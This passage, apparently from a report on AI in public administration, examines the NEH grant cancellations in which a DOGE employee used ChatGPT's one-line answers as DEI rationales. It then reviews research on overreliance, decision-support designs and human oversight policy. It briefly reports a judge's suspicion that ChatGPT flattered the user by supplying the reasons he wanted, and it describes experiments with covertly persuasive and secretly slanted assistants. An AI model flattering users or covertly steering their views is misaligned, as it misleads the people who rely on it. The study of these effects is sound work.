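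New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, has tested AI on explanatory notes, which tell readers what each clause of a bill does. The notes resemble the preambles that DOT wants Gemini to write, but the AI is explaining clauses that already exist. A bad note could mislead members of parliament about a threshold in a bill without changing the threshold itself. In its test, the office explicitly considered over-reliance and control over its data.

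Brazil's Chamber of Deputies gives its staff more freedom. The chamber first used its Ulysses programme to analyse and classify legislative material, and is now adding an internal chatbot and making it easier for staff to use Claude, Gemini and GPT. An employee could use one of these to summarise a bill, much as the Italians do. But if the employee asks one to draft a new bill, they are in the same position as the DOT official with the bearing rule, although elected deputies still have to vote on the result.

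In Estonia, a member of the public used a home-made AI tool to find mistakes in legislation that had let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. Prime Minister Kristen Michal has since encouraged parliament to consider checking bills with AI. An AI checker can miss errors or raise false alarms, but it cannot change the law unless somebody accepts its correction.

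## Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT

Outsiders rarely see what officials ask a chatbot. A lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants made public one prompt and many of the answers, as well as emails and sworn testimony from the people who used the prompt and answers.

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that pays for research, archives, museums and teaching. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grantees received notices cancelling grants worth over $100 million in total. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), the Authors Guild and several scholars were among those who sued. On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful (*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*).

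### How the cancellation lists came together

Panels of scholars and NEH staff first assess grant applications. By law, the agency's chairperson then awards grants after hearing from a council of private citizens with expertise in the humanities. The agency had almost never revoked a grant. Adam Wolfson, a senior official, could recall only "a couple" of cases in about twenty years, involving grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

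In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant made since January 2021 as having a high, medium, low or not applicable connection to these subjects. They did not cancel any grants at this stage.

On 12 March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or handled grants before that year. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot" and sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The same day, Cavanaugh sent the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years with about $322 million still unspent.

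Fox then turned to grants the staff had marked "not applicable". He testified that he wanted to find more grants to put on "the road to termination". He gave ChatGPT the short descriptions from the agency's spreadsheet and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI". The answer had to begin with yes or no and be under 120 characters, or about twenty words. Fox sent it 1,162 descriptions, according to an evidence index published by ACLS. He did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

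Some of the answers make little sense. One grant paid for a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes. ChatGPT answered yes, restated the description and added the tag "#DEI", without mentioning any link to diversity. Another grant would have let the Boston Symphony Orchestra digitise ageing tapes of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979. ChatGPT counted this as DEI because it meant sharing "valuable cultural heritage".

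The plastics answer also suggests that nobody checked the answers closely. It is nearly 180 characters long and contains the phrase "this description", which the prompt in ACLS's index prohibited. Either Fox used a different prompt for that grant, or ChatGPT did not follow his instructions and he kept the answer anyway.

McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to satisfy him. That is possible, but the wording of the question could explain much of the result, because almost any work on history or culture relates "at all" to somebody's idea of inclusion. Researchers could test this by sending ChatGPT the same descriptions with a definition of DEI and a more neutral question, then counting how many answers change.

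Fox put the answers into the cancellation lists as a "DEI rationale" for each grant. According to ACLS, he simply marked all the grants that the staff had flagged as DEI. The lists included about 1,477 grants. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

### A signature without a decision

Congress gave authority over NEH grants to the chairperson, but McDonald testified that he did not know Fox had used ChatGPT to produce the rationales. He also said he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. When lawyers showed him examples, he agreed that some of the rationales did not support the DEI label.

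McDonald objected to only part of the exercise. He testified that the aim was to "start afresh" with "a clean slate", and his staff had produced the first ratings. But on 1 April he wrote to Fox that DOGE should let a grant continue if its rationale showed no DEI component. In the same email he conceded, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

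The day before, Fox had told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer that he "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

DOGE drafted the notices, and Fox sent them from an email account outside the agency. McDonald had let DOGE use his name, and he presumed that someone at DOGE had typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom. He later claimed to have been "the final decider", but he could not explain why a project to add 200 entries to an encyclopedia of Virginia had kept its grant when others had not.

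The notices gave different reasons from ChatGPT's. In the version McMahon quotes, the agency told grantees that it was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. It also said their grants did not comply with the agreed terms, although DOGE had not checked whether any grantee had broken them. The orchestra could not have learned from such a letter that ChatGPT had classified its concert tapes as DEI.

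A court that had only the letter would have seen the right official's name and a formal reason. McMahon also had the emails and testimony, so she could go further than the Canadian judge in *Haghshenas*, who was satisfied that a visa officer had made the decision. She concluded that McDonald's name was "a fig leaf" for decisions that Fox and Cavanaugh had made.

### What the court held

McMahon found three violations. First, DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. The government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE was purely advisory and that Congress had not created it. McMahon reasoned that such a body has no power over NEH grants, and that a president cannot use an executive order to give it power that Congress gave to someone else. This holding would be the same if Fox had chosen the grants without ChatGPT.

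The cancellations also violated the right to free speech. A government may choose to fund only its own message when it is the speaker, but when it runs a programme to support private speech, it may not withdraw money because it dislikes a viewpoint. McMahon found that NEH grants support private speech, since grantees own their work and publish it with a disclaimer that the views are not necessarily the agency's.

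The government replied that it need not subsidise every kind of speech. McMahon answered that in the main precedents the government cited, Congress itself had limited what the money could support. Here Congress had told the NEH to support work reflecting the "diversity and richness" of American culture, but DOGE was cancelling grants for a quality that the statute encourages.

Third, the court found that the government had violated equal protection by sorting grants explicitly by race, sex, religion and similar traits, with no rational link to a legitimate purpose, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, an advocacy group's page on the case, notes that DOGE searched for words such as "LGBTQ" and "Indigenous" but not for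 "white" or "heterosexual".

McMahon did not rule on whether the cancellations were arbitrary, the test that a transport regulation would face. Recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether an ordinary federal court can hear a claim that grant cancellations were arbitrary, and the plaintiffs could get the same remedy without it. She therefore left open whether an agency may cancel a grant based on a chatbot's one-line answer, if the right official does so for a permitted reason. Press accounts can leave a different impression. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, for example, reports the plaintiffs' argument that the cuts were "arbitrary and capricious" alongside the judge's findings.

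### "The devil made me do it"

The government suggested that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". She reasoned that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and then adopted the answers as its own. The government could not name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. Fox also defended the results under oath, testifying that a documentary on Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust was "inherently related to DEI".

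Fox's constant agreement with ChatGPT does not prove that he was rubber-stamping. But he could not judge whether its answers were good, because he had not read the applications and did not know what "DEI" meant in ChatGPT's answers.

McMahon's reasoning is easy to apply here because the question Fox put to ChatGPT contained the forbidden criterion. Fox could instead have asked which grants had the least scholarly value, and ChatGPT could have marked down work about minorities. DOGE would still have chosen the tool and adopted its answers, but the grantees would have found it much harder to prove that viewpoint played any part.

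### The appeal

The court ordered the government to rescind the cancellations and barred it from giving the money to anyone else. The Spokesman-Review notes that the order does not require immediate payment. The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026. In August McMahon reserved 2.5% of the funds for possible lawyers' fees; the plaintiffs had asked for 15%. The Constitutional Accountability Center still listed the appeal as undecided in mid-November. ACLS (2026) has pursued a separate appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes.

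The appeal judges could decide the case without discussing ChatGPT. The government argues that disputes over cancelled grants are about contracts and belong in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court for money claims against the government. McMahon rejected this argument because the grantees relied on the Constitution and the limits of DOGE's power, and because that court cannot order the remedy they wanted.

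The finding about who decided may also be challenged on appeal. McMahon ruled without a trial, which a judge may do only if no important fact is in genuine dispute, and McDonald had testified that he made the final decisions. She held that the documents contradicted him too thoroughly for his testimony to matter. If the appeal judges disagree, a trial might be needed to establish his role. The free-speech ruling could still stand, because McDonald had no more right than Fox to cancel grants for their viewpoint.

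### Reasons for an outcome already sought

It is tempting to describe this as a case in which ChatGPT cancelled the grants, but the numbers suggest otherwise. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE cancelled solely because it had identified them as related to DEI, and Cavanaugh agreed that no such grant could stay on the "keep" list. About 420 other grants were on the cancellation lists too:

| | Cancelled | Kept | Share cancelled |
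|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as DEI | 1,057 | 0 | 100% |
| Others | about 420 | about 40 | about 91% |

On these figures, the DEI label raised a grant's chance of cancellation by only about 9 percentage points. The comparison is rough, because some labels came from the staff's ratings rather than ChatGPT, and the two groups of grants differed in other ways. But DOGE listed about 97% of all these grants for cancellation, so no label could have made much difference. Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear that they also wanted to end grants that "didn't fit the priorities of the new administration".

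ChatGPT produced a separate reason for each grant, which made the list look as if someone had reviewed each grant individually. Tasioulas worried about machines that justify a result with reasons that played no part in reaching it. Here, people already had the result in mind and used a machine to write the justification.

Fox and Cavanaugh did not weigh ChatGPT's answers against anything else, so this was not deliberative use. It was not quite determinative either, because although a yes meant that a grant would be cancelled, grants that got a no were likely to be cancelled too. People still made the decisions, but the official whom Congress had put in charge did not.

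### Would a better model have changed the result?

A better model, given a definition of DEI and the full applications, would probably have classified the plastics history and the concert tapes as unrelated to DEI. But DOGE also cancelled nine out of ten grants that ChatGPT had classified that way.

The Holocaust documentary does concern women and a persecuted minority, so even an accurate model might well have linked it to DEI. More accurate labels would have helped DOGE single out the viewpoint it disliked. McMahon wrote that it did not matter whether the classifications were coherent, because DOGE was deliberately trying to eliminate grants because of the ideas it saw in them. DOGE also lacked legal authority, which a better model could not have given it.

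Better answers might even have made the cancellations harder to resist. McDonald could object to the absurd rationales, which later embarrassed the government's witnesses, but he would have had less reason to look closely at plausible ones. A more capable model might also have asked Fox what he meant by DEI, or warned him that a short description was not enough to judge by, but Fox could have ignored it.

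### Which safeguards would have mattered

Requiring a human to sign every decision would not have helped, because the notices already carried the right official's name. Adding deliberately wrong answers to ChatGPT's output would have shown that Fox did not catch them, but he had little reason to care because he was looking for grants to cancel.

The NEH also had enough time for a proper review. At half an hour each, its specialists could have reviewed all 1,162 applications in 581 hours, or about a week and a half for ten people. The president's order of 26 February had given agencies 30 days to review their grants.

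Neither Fox nor McDonald could review the grants meaningfully. Fox could change the result in practice, but he had no legal authority and had read only the descriptions. McDonald had the formal authority, but DOGE had not told him that the rationales came from ChatGPT, and it overruled him when he objected. Knowing their source might have led him to object more strongly, though his earlier objections had achieved nothing.

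The agency could have ensured that only the chairman could cancel grants, and only one at a time, after entering a reason himself. McDonald might still have given in to the pressure, but he would have had to put his own reason on record 1,477 times.

Grantees could also have caught many of the mistakes, but the notices claimed that "exceptional circumstances" ruled out the usual notification process. If the orchestra had received ChatGPT's sentence and two weeks to reply, it could have answered in a paragraph. The reply would have mattered only if somebody outside DOGE had to read it and could reinstate the grant.

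The safeguards that worked were a statute that named the decision-maker and a court that could demand the records. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which showed that anyone had used AI. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, it handed over about 3,700 more, including the evidence about ChatGPT. Some messages may be permanently lost. McDonald testified that he had set his messages on the app Signal to delete within days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

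The court's protection was also slow. In the summer of 2025 McMahon suspended the cancellations and stopped the agency from giving the money to others, but she did not order it to pay the grantees. Her final ruling came 13 months after the notices. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University, alleged that her fellowship had required her to take leave from teaching to write a book in 2025. When she won, the fellowship year had been over for four months.

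## Experiments on tools that support reasoning instead of giving answers

Justin Fox, who was looking for grants to cancel, asked ChatGPT for one-line answers, which left a reader little to do except accept them. But many officials want to decide well, and researchers have tested whether software can help them without doing their thinking for them.

### Four designs for one benefit claim

Take the disability claim with the 140-page file again. On page 40, an assessor reports that the claimant can sit for an hour. A hospital letter on page 87 describes damage to her spine that makes twenty minutes painful. Her former employer notes that she held a desk job until March. An agency could present its software's work to the officer in four ways:

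| Design | What happens | If the software overlooks the hospital letter |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first, then see the advice | The officer reads the file and enters "grant" with a reason, then sees a recommendation to refuse | She has probably read the letter and can keep to her view |
| Evidence for and against, with no recommendation | She sees the letter listed in favour of the claim, and the assessor's report and employer's note against it | The list in favour is empty |
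| Questions about her draft | She drafts a refusal, and the tool asks how the assessor's finding fits with page 87 | The tool never asks |
| Recommendation with an explanation | She sees "refuse", because the claimant can sit for an hour and recently did desk work | The explanation is accurate but incomplete |

Deciding first and drafting first both require the officer to form her own view, so they save less time. The other two designs can save her much of the reading, but she then depends on what the software found, as caseworkers do when they use summaries of asylum interviews.

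### Deciding before the advice appears

The best-known test of making people think first comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In the study, 199 paid online workers looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong a quarter of the time. In those cases it missed the main source of carbohydrates, such as a portion of rice, and suggested replacing something else. Participants could see the rice in the photograph, much as an officer could find the hospital letter in the file.

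Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others used one of three designs meant to keep them from accepting it quickly, a technique psychologists call *cognitive forcing*. They had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. Another group had no AI.

| Share who picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
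|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers and reduced the share of people who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. People using these designs still did much worse than people with no AI, and the three designs did not differ significantly from each other. The experiment therefore supports slowing people down more clearly than it supports having them decide first.

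Forcing also made almost no difference across all the questions. Going by the averages in the table, when the AI was right, about 72% of people who saw its suggestion at once chose correctly, compared with 67% under forcing. That gap may be due to chance. If it is real, the small loss on good advice nearly cancelled the large gain on bad advice, because good advice was three times as common. On these figures, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. An agency whose AI is wrong less often might still want forcing if a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong grant.

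Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They were only slightly less willing to use them often, at 3.62 compared with 3.78 on a five-point scale, and the difference could be due to chance. When the advice was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An agency that chooses software by asking staff whether they would keep using it, as the Home Office did in its asylum pilots, could end up with the tool that helps staff catch the fewest errors.

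The improvement was also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, making participants stop and think raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among those who enjoyed it. Among those who did not, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been due to chance. In a benefit office, the officers who like working through difficult files might gain most from this approach.

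Forming a view before seeing the advice also gives limited protection against repeated bad advice. In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed, and over 300 trials their own judgements became more biased. An officer who decides first on every claim could still pick up a tool's bias from the recommendations she sees afterwards.

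### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, which gives people evidence to rely on instead of recommendations. The user chooses a hypothesis, such as that the claimant cannot do desk work, and the tool supplies evidence for and against it. The tool may also rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the user decides which to explore.

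Two experiments had different results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked people to judge whether a house's price was low, medium or high based on six of its features. Participants who saw evidence for and against each option were more accurate and relied less on the AI than those who received a recommendation. They were also slightly more likely to ignore the AI when it would have helped.

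Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no significant improvement. His participants estimated how likely it was that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 personal characteristics. He divided them at random into five groups. One had no help, one saw a recommendation, one saw evidence, one saw both, and one could open the evidence for and against by clicking two buttons. He scored each estimate by its squared distance from the truth:

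*score = (estimated probability − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 if not, and a lower score is better. An estimate of 80% scores 0.04 for someone above the median and 0.64 for someone below it. Participants were paid a £3 fee plus a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy, with no bonus if they always answered 50%. Even with that incentive, people in the evaluative group engaged only superficially with the evidence.

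Le and colleagues showed some evidence by default, while Kornowicz's evaluative group had to ask for it, which may explain the results. Kornowicz's "evidence" was also a breakdown of how each characteristic had moved a statistical model's estimate, which is harder to use than a hospital letter. A list of evidence can also work as a recommendation even if nobody intends it to, because an officer who sees one item in favour of a claim and six against it can infer which decision the list supports.

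People seem to value evidence they can check. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online workers a language model's verdicts on factual claims, with two source documents one click away. Whether the model was right or wrong, participants most often named the documents as the most useful information. They opened the documents less when the model also gave a plain-language explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak. Participants who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence.

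The changes made to the experiment are also relevant to benefit offices. In early trials with no time limit, participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study how people used the AI, so they set a five-minute limit and asked whether to use the AI's prediction instead of whether the claim was true. Officials who must clear a file every few minutes work under conditions like those of the revised experiment. If they had more time and were asked "is this claimant entitled?" instead of "do you accept this draft?", they might rely more on the documents, as participants in the early trials often did.

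Links to sources are a weaker version of the same idea. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people clicked on at least one of a model's sources only 22–28% of the time. Caseworkers might likewise ignore many of the page references in a summary.

### Questions about the user's own draft

Language models make the third design practical because they can respond to an officer's reasoning in ordinary language, but few researchers have tried it. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on decision-making with language models and identified 17 roles that researchers had given the model. In 19 papers, the model made a prediction and explained it. In eight, it supplied counterarguments, for example as a devil's advocate against a group's majority. In only two did researchers tell it to support the user's reasoning without giving a definite answer.

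One of those two studies found that when the tool left users to work out the answer, they rejected its advice too often, including when it was good. Chappidi and colleagues report that people using tools that broke a decision into steps said they made better-informed decisions, but often found the work more demanding and were less satisfied with it.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites some encouraging research in which people got better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about a model's answer. It distinguishes these from clarifying questions, which a chatbot asks to find out what the user wants. A clarifying question such as "Do you want a short letter or a long one?" would not help the officer notice page 87.

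Some systems show the model the human's opinion before asking for its own, and Chappidi and colleagues warn that this can slant the model towards agreement. If the officer's draft refusal is in the prompt, a tool meant to question the refusal may praise it instead. The agency could have the model list the main evidence on both sides before it sees the draft, then ask about whatever the draft leaves out. The tool would still not ask about the letter if the model's own list omitted it.

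### Explanations and the performance of the pair

The fourth design, a recommendation with reasons attached, is the most common and has the longest record. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They found that neither adding an explanation nor telling people the AI's confidence level made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

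Their main result is that pairs of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23), though they did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. Where the AI was better than the person, adding the person usually lowered accuracy, as supporters of AI judges would predict.

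The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern, with an AI of the same accuracy in each:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

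Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. An agency that gives AI drafts to new officers because they need the most help may therefore be giving them to the people least able to check them.

The type of task also mattered. People working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), but slightly better when creating something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The second figure could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

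A ruling on a benefit claim involves both kinds of task, since granting or refusing the claim is a choice and writing the letter is creation. The contrast suggests that software would help more if the officer decided first and then had it write the letter. Nevada's procedure combines the two tasks, because the system drafts a ruling that already contains the outcome. But the evidence for separating them is indirect. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and the average gain in those three was not statistically significant.

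Most of these experiments predate modern language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, explanations and a division of labour were both associated with larger gains over people working alone. Those two findings are exploratory, because the studies that used explanations may have differed in other ways, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

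Explanations may have a mixed record because some take too much effort to check. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check. An official can verify "Refuse, because the assessor found on page 40 that she can sit for an hour" in a minute, but confirming that nothing in the other 139 pages outweighs that finding takes as long as reading the file.

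### What direct answers do to later judgement

Most of these experiments measure one session, but Spatola studied what happens after that. He found that people relied increasingly on tools that gave direct answers instead of supporting deliberation. When the tool later gave wrong guidance, that reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious errors. An agency could therefore introduce a tool, measure faster work and good decisions in the first month, and miss that its officers were losing the habit of checking.

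His article gives no sample sizes or error rates, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. His work also does not show that guidance solves the problem. According to Kornowicz, Spatola found in 2024 that explanatory guidance from a chatbot did not improve results, because users often cared mainly about efficiency.

Newer trials with language models are consistent with his concern. *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* (Mansoor) reports on an MIT study that followed 67 people for four weeks. Chatbots were useful for detecting fake news, but relying on them too much could weaken people's own ability to recognise it. For an agency, this would matter most when the software was down or when officials had to assess a kind of claim that the software handled badly.

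*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports another experiment, in which 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a language model that researchers had seeded with plausible errors. Careful users made sure they understood the task first and went through the material in detail. The others skipped that step, pasted whole paragraphs, and accepted false statements even after hesitating over them. Software could record some of these habits, so before anyone found a wrong decision, an agency might notice that an officer was pasting whole paragraphs. The agency would have to avoid punishing officers who paste text they have checked.

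PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports an experiment in which 485 people solved puzzles with an AI assistant, half of them with 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit generally reduced accuracy, but participants still relied heavily on the assistant. In the same series of experiments, people who enjoyed thinking hard were better at rejecting wrong answers.

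### Slanted writing assistants

All four designs assume that the officer can tell the tool's view from her own, which becomes difficult when the tool helps her write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

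People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the others to argue its side. Laziness explains only part of this, since they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Even those who spent four to six minutes on the post were affected. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that it is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Most did not notice the slant, and even when the assistant contradicted their likely earlier opinion, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

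Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same kind of shift in two further experiments with 2,582 people, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The experiments were published in March 2026 and covered topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. The Transmitter reports that neither warning participants about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards made a difference.

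An officer might type "The claimant's evidence about sitting" and see the suggestion "is not supported by the assessor's findings". A model trained on an agency's past letters would pick up this slant without anyone intending it if most of the letters were refusals. Even if the officer rejected the suggestion, it could still turn her attention to the assessor. In the decide-first design, it would therefore be safer to keep the writing assistant off until she has recorded her view.

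### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a large field experiment from November 2026 in which hidden influence looked much weaker. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

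The covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, roughly a sixth of the shift in the survey by Jakesch and colleagues. Differences between the studies could explain the gap. Participants in the earlier experiment had to write an argument on the survey's subject and answered the survey minutes later, whereas Kalla's participants encountered the subject only when it happened to come up.

The effects of AI persuasion also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with AI moved people's views by 12.9 percentage points at first, but the shift was only 1.9 points when researchers contacted them again months later. Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that AI has not shown the same persuasive power in the real world as in such studies.

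This is fairly reassuring for elections because, as Kalla points out, a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. But a benefits officer cannot choose whether to read the argument. Her employer gives her a reasoned case for refusal with every file, which is closer to the open conversation than to the covert one. She also decides within minutes of reading it, so a claimant she refuses still loses the benefit even if, months later, the officer's opinion of the claimant's spinal condition returns to what it was.

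*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested two kinds of chatbot notice on 60 British policy issues. A plain label had little effect, but telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its influence on every issue. An agency could do something similar by having its software title an argument "the case for refusal" and show it next to the case for granting. But the agency could not warn people about a slant it had not discovered.

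### From paid online workers to trained officials

Most participants in these experiments were paid online workers who did short tasks. Buçinca and colleagues paid $2.50 for about 15 minutes. An official has training, knows the law, and may have to defend the decision on appeal, all of which might help her catch errors. The evidence of automation bias is also weaker among experts doing their own jobs. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that online workers gained less from generative AI than other people did, but a larger average gain doesn't show that those other people caught more of its mistakes.

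Other differences make the experiments look too optimistic. In the meal task, one suggestion in four was wrong, so participants had good reason to stay alert. An official whose tool is wrong three times in a hundred may go days without seeing an error. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the economist Dell'Acqua argues that people have less reason to pay attention as AI improves, so a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions by the person and the AI together. To test this, he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each.

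The meal task also had a right answer that the researchers knew. But whether a claimant who can sit for twenty minutes is fit for work depends partly on what the law means by fitness. An experiment can show whether a design helps officers find the hospital letter, but not whether they then give it the right weight.

The direction of the results probably carries over to officials better than their size, because officials also find it easier to accept a suggestion than to check it. A decide-first rule may not triple their success against wrong drafts, and evidence lists may not help them at all, since the two main tests had conflicting results.

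An agency could find out by assigning the four designs to its own officers at random and planting wrong drafts, or wrong lists and questions, in their work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share of errors caught, it would need about 160 planted errors per design. With 50 officers and four designs, that is about 13 errors per officer, or somewhat more if officers differ greatly. The agency should also count the sound drafts officers spoil and the minutes they spend. It should repeat the test after six months, because by then some officers under the decide-first rule might be entering a quick "refuse" on every file just to make the recommendation appear.

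## Rules and institutions that could make human control real

An agency that tested its own officers in this way would do more than most rules on human oversight demand. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms. None required an agency to find out, before adopting a tool, whether its staff could oversee it.

### What 41 policies ask of people

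Green sorted the documents by what they ask for:

| Requirement | Documents | Example | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | A token signature is enough to escape the rule |
| An official with discretion over the result | 14 | The Loomis ruling | People often override good advice and follow bad advice |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | A Washington State law on facial recognition | No document gives a standard for what is meaningful |

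He argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges often override recommendations to release people and detain them instead. Documents that call for meaningful input usually call for reviewers who are free to disagree, understand the system and consider all the evidence. But judges have long been free to disagree, explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists even when people are trained and explicitly told to verify the advice.

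Green also sees a contradiction when an agency buys a prediction tool because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions.

His conclusion is somewhat too broad, since Allegheny County's hotline workers, whom he mentions, did catch many wrong scores. Regulators in Britain and California have also written fuller definitions of human involvement since his survey. But these definitions specify what a reviewer must be able to do, and an agency can meet them without knowing how many errors its reviewers miss.

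### How oversight can protect a bad tool

Green's second complaint is that a promise of oversight makes a poor tool easier to adopt. If officials have to override a system often because nobody trusts it, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it. He finds the same evasion in the limits that the Loomis ruling put on risk scores, because a score is useful only if it improves some sentences, which means changing them.

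The promise of human review also lets an agency praise its tool, then play down the tool's role when criticized. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When critics objected, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

When something goes wrong, the reviewer is the easiest person to blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the chief said that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the software misidentified people 96% of the time, and the detective had not chosen to buy it.

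### Making the agency justify the tool first

Green would put the burden on the agency instead. Before adopting a tool for high-stakes decisions, it would have to publish a report showing that the tool suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, he would ban outright. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is:

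- If the decision needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, the tool can do most or all of the work.
- If the decision needs much discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
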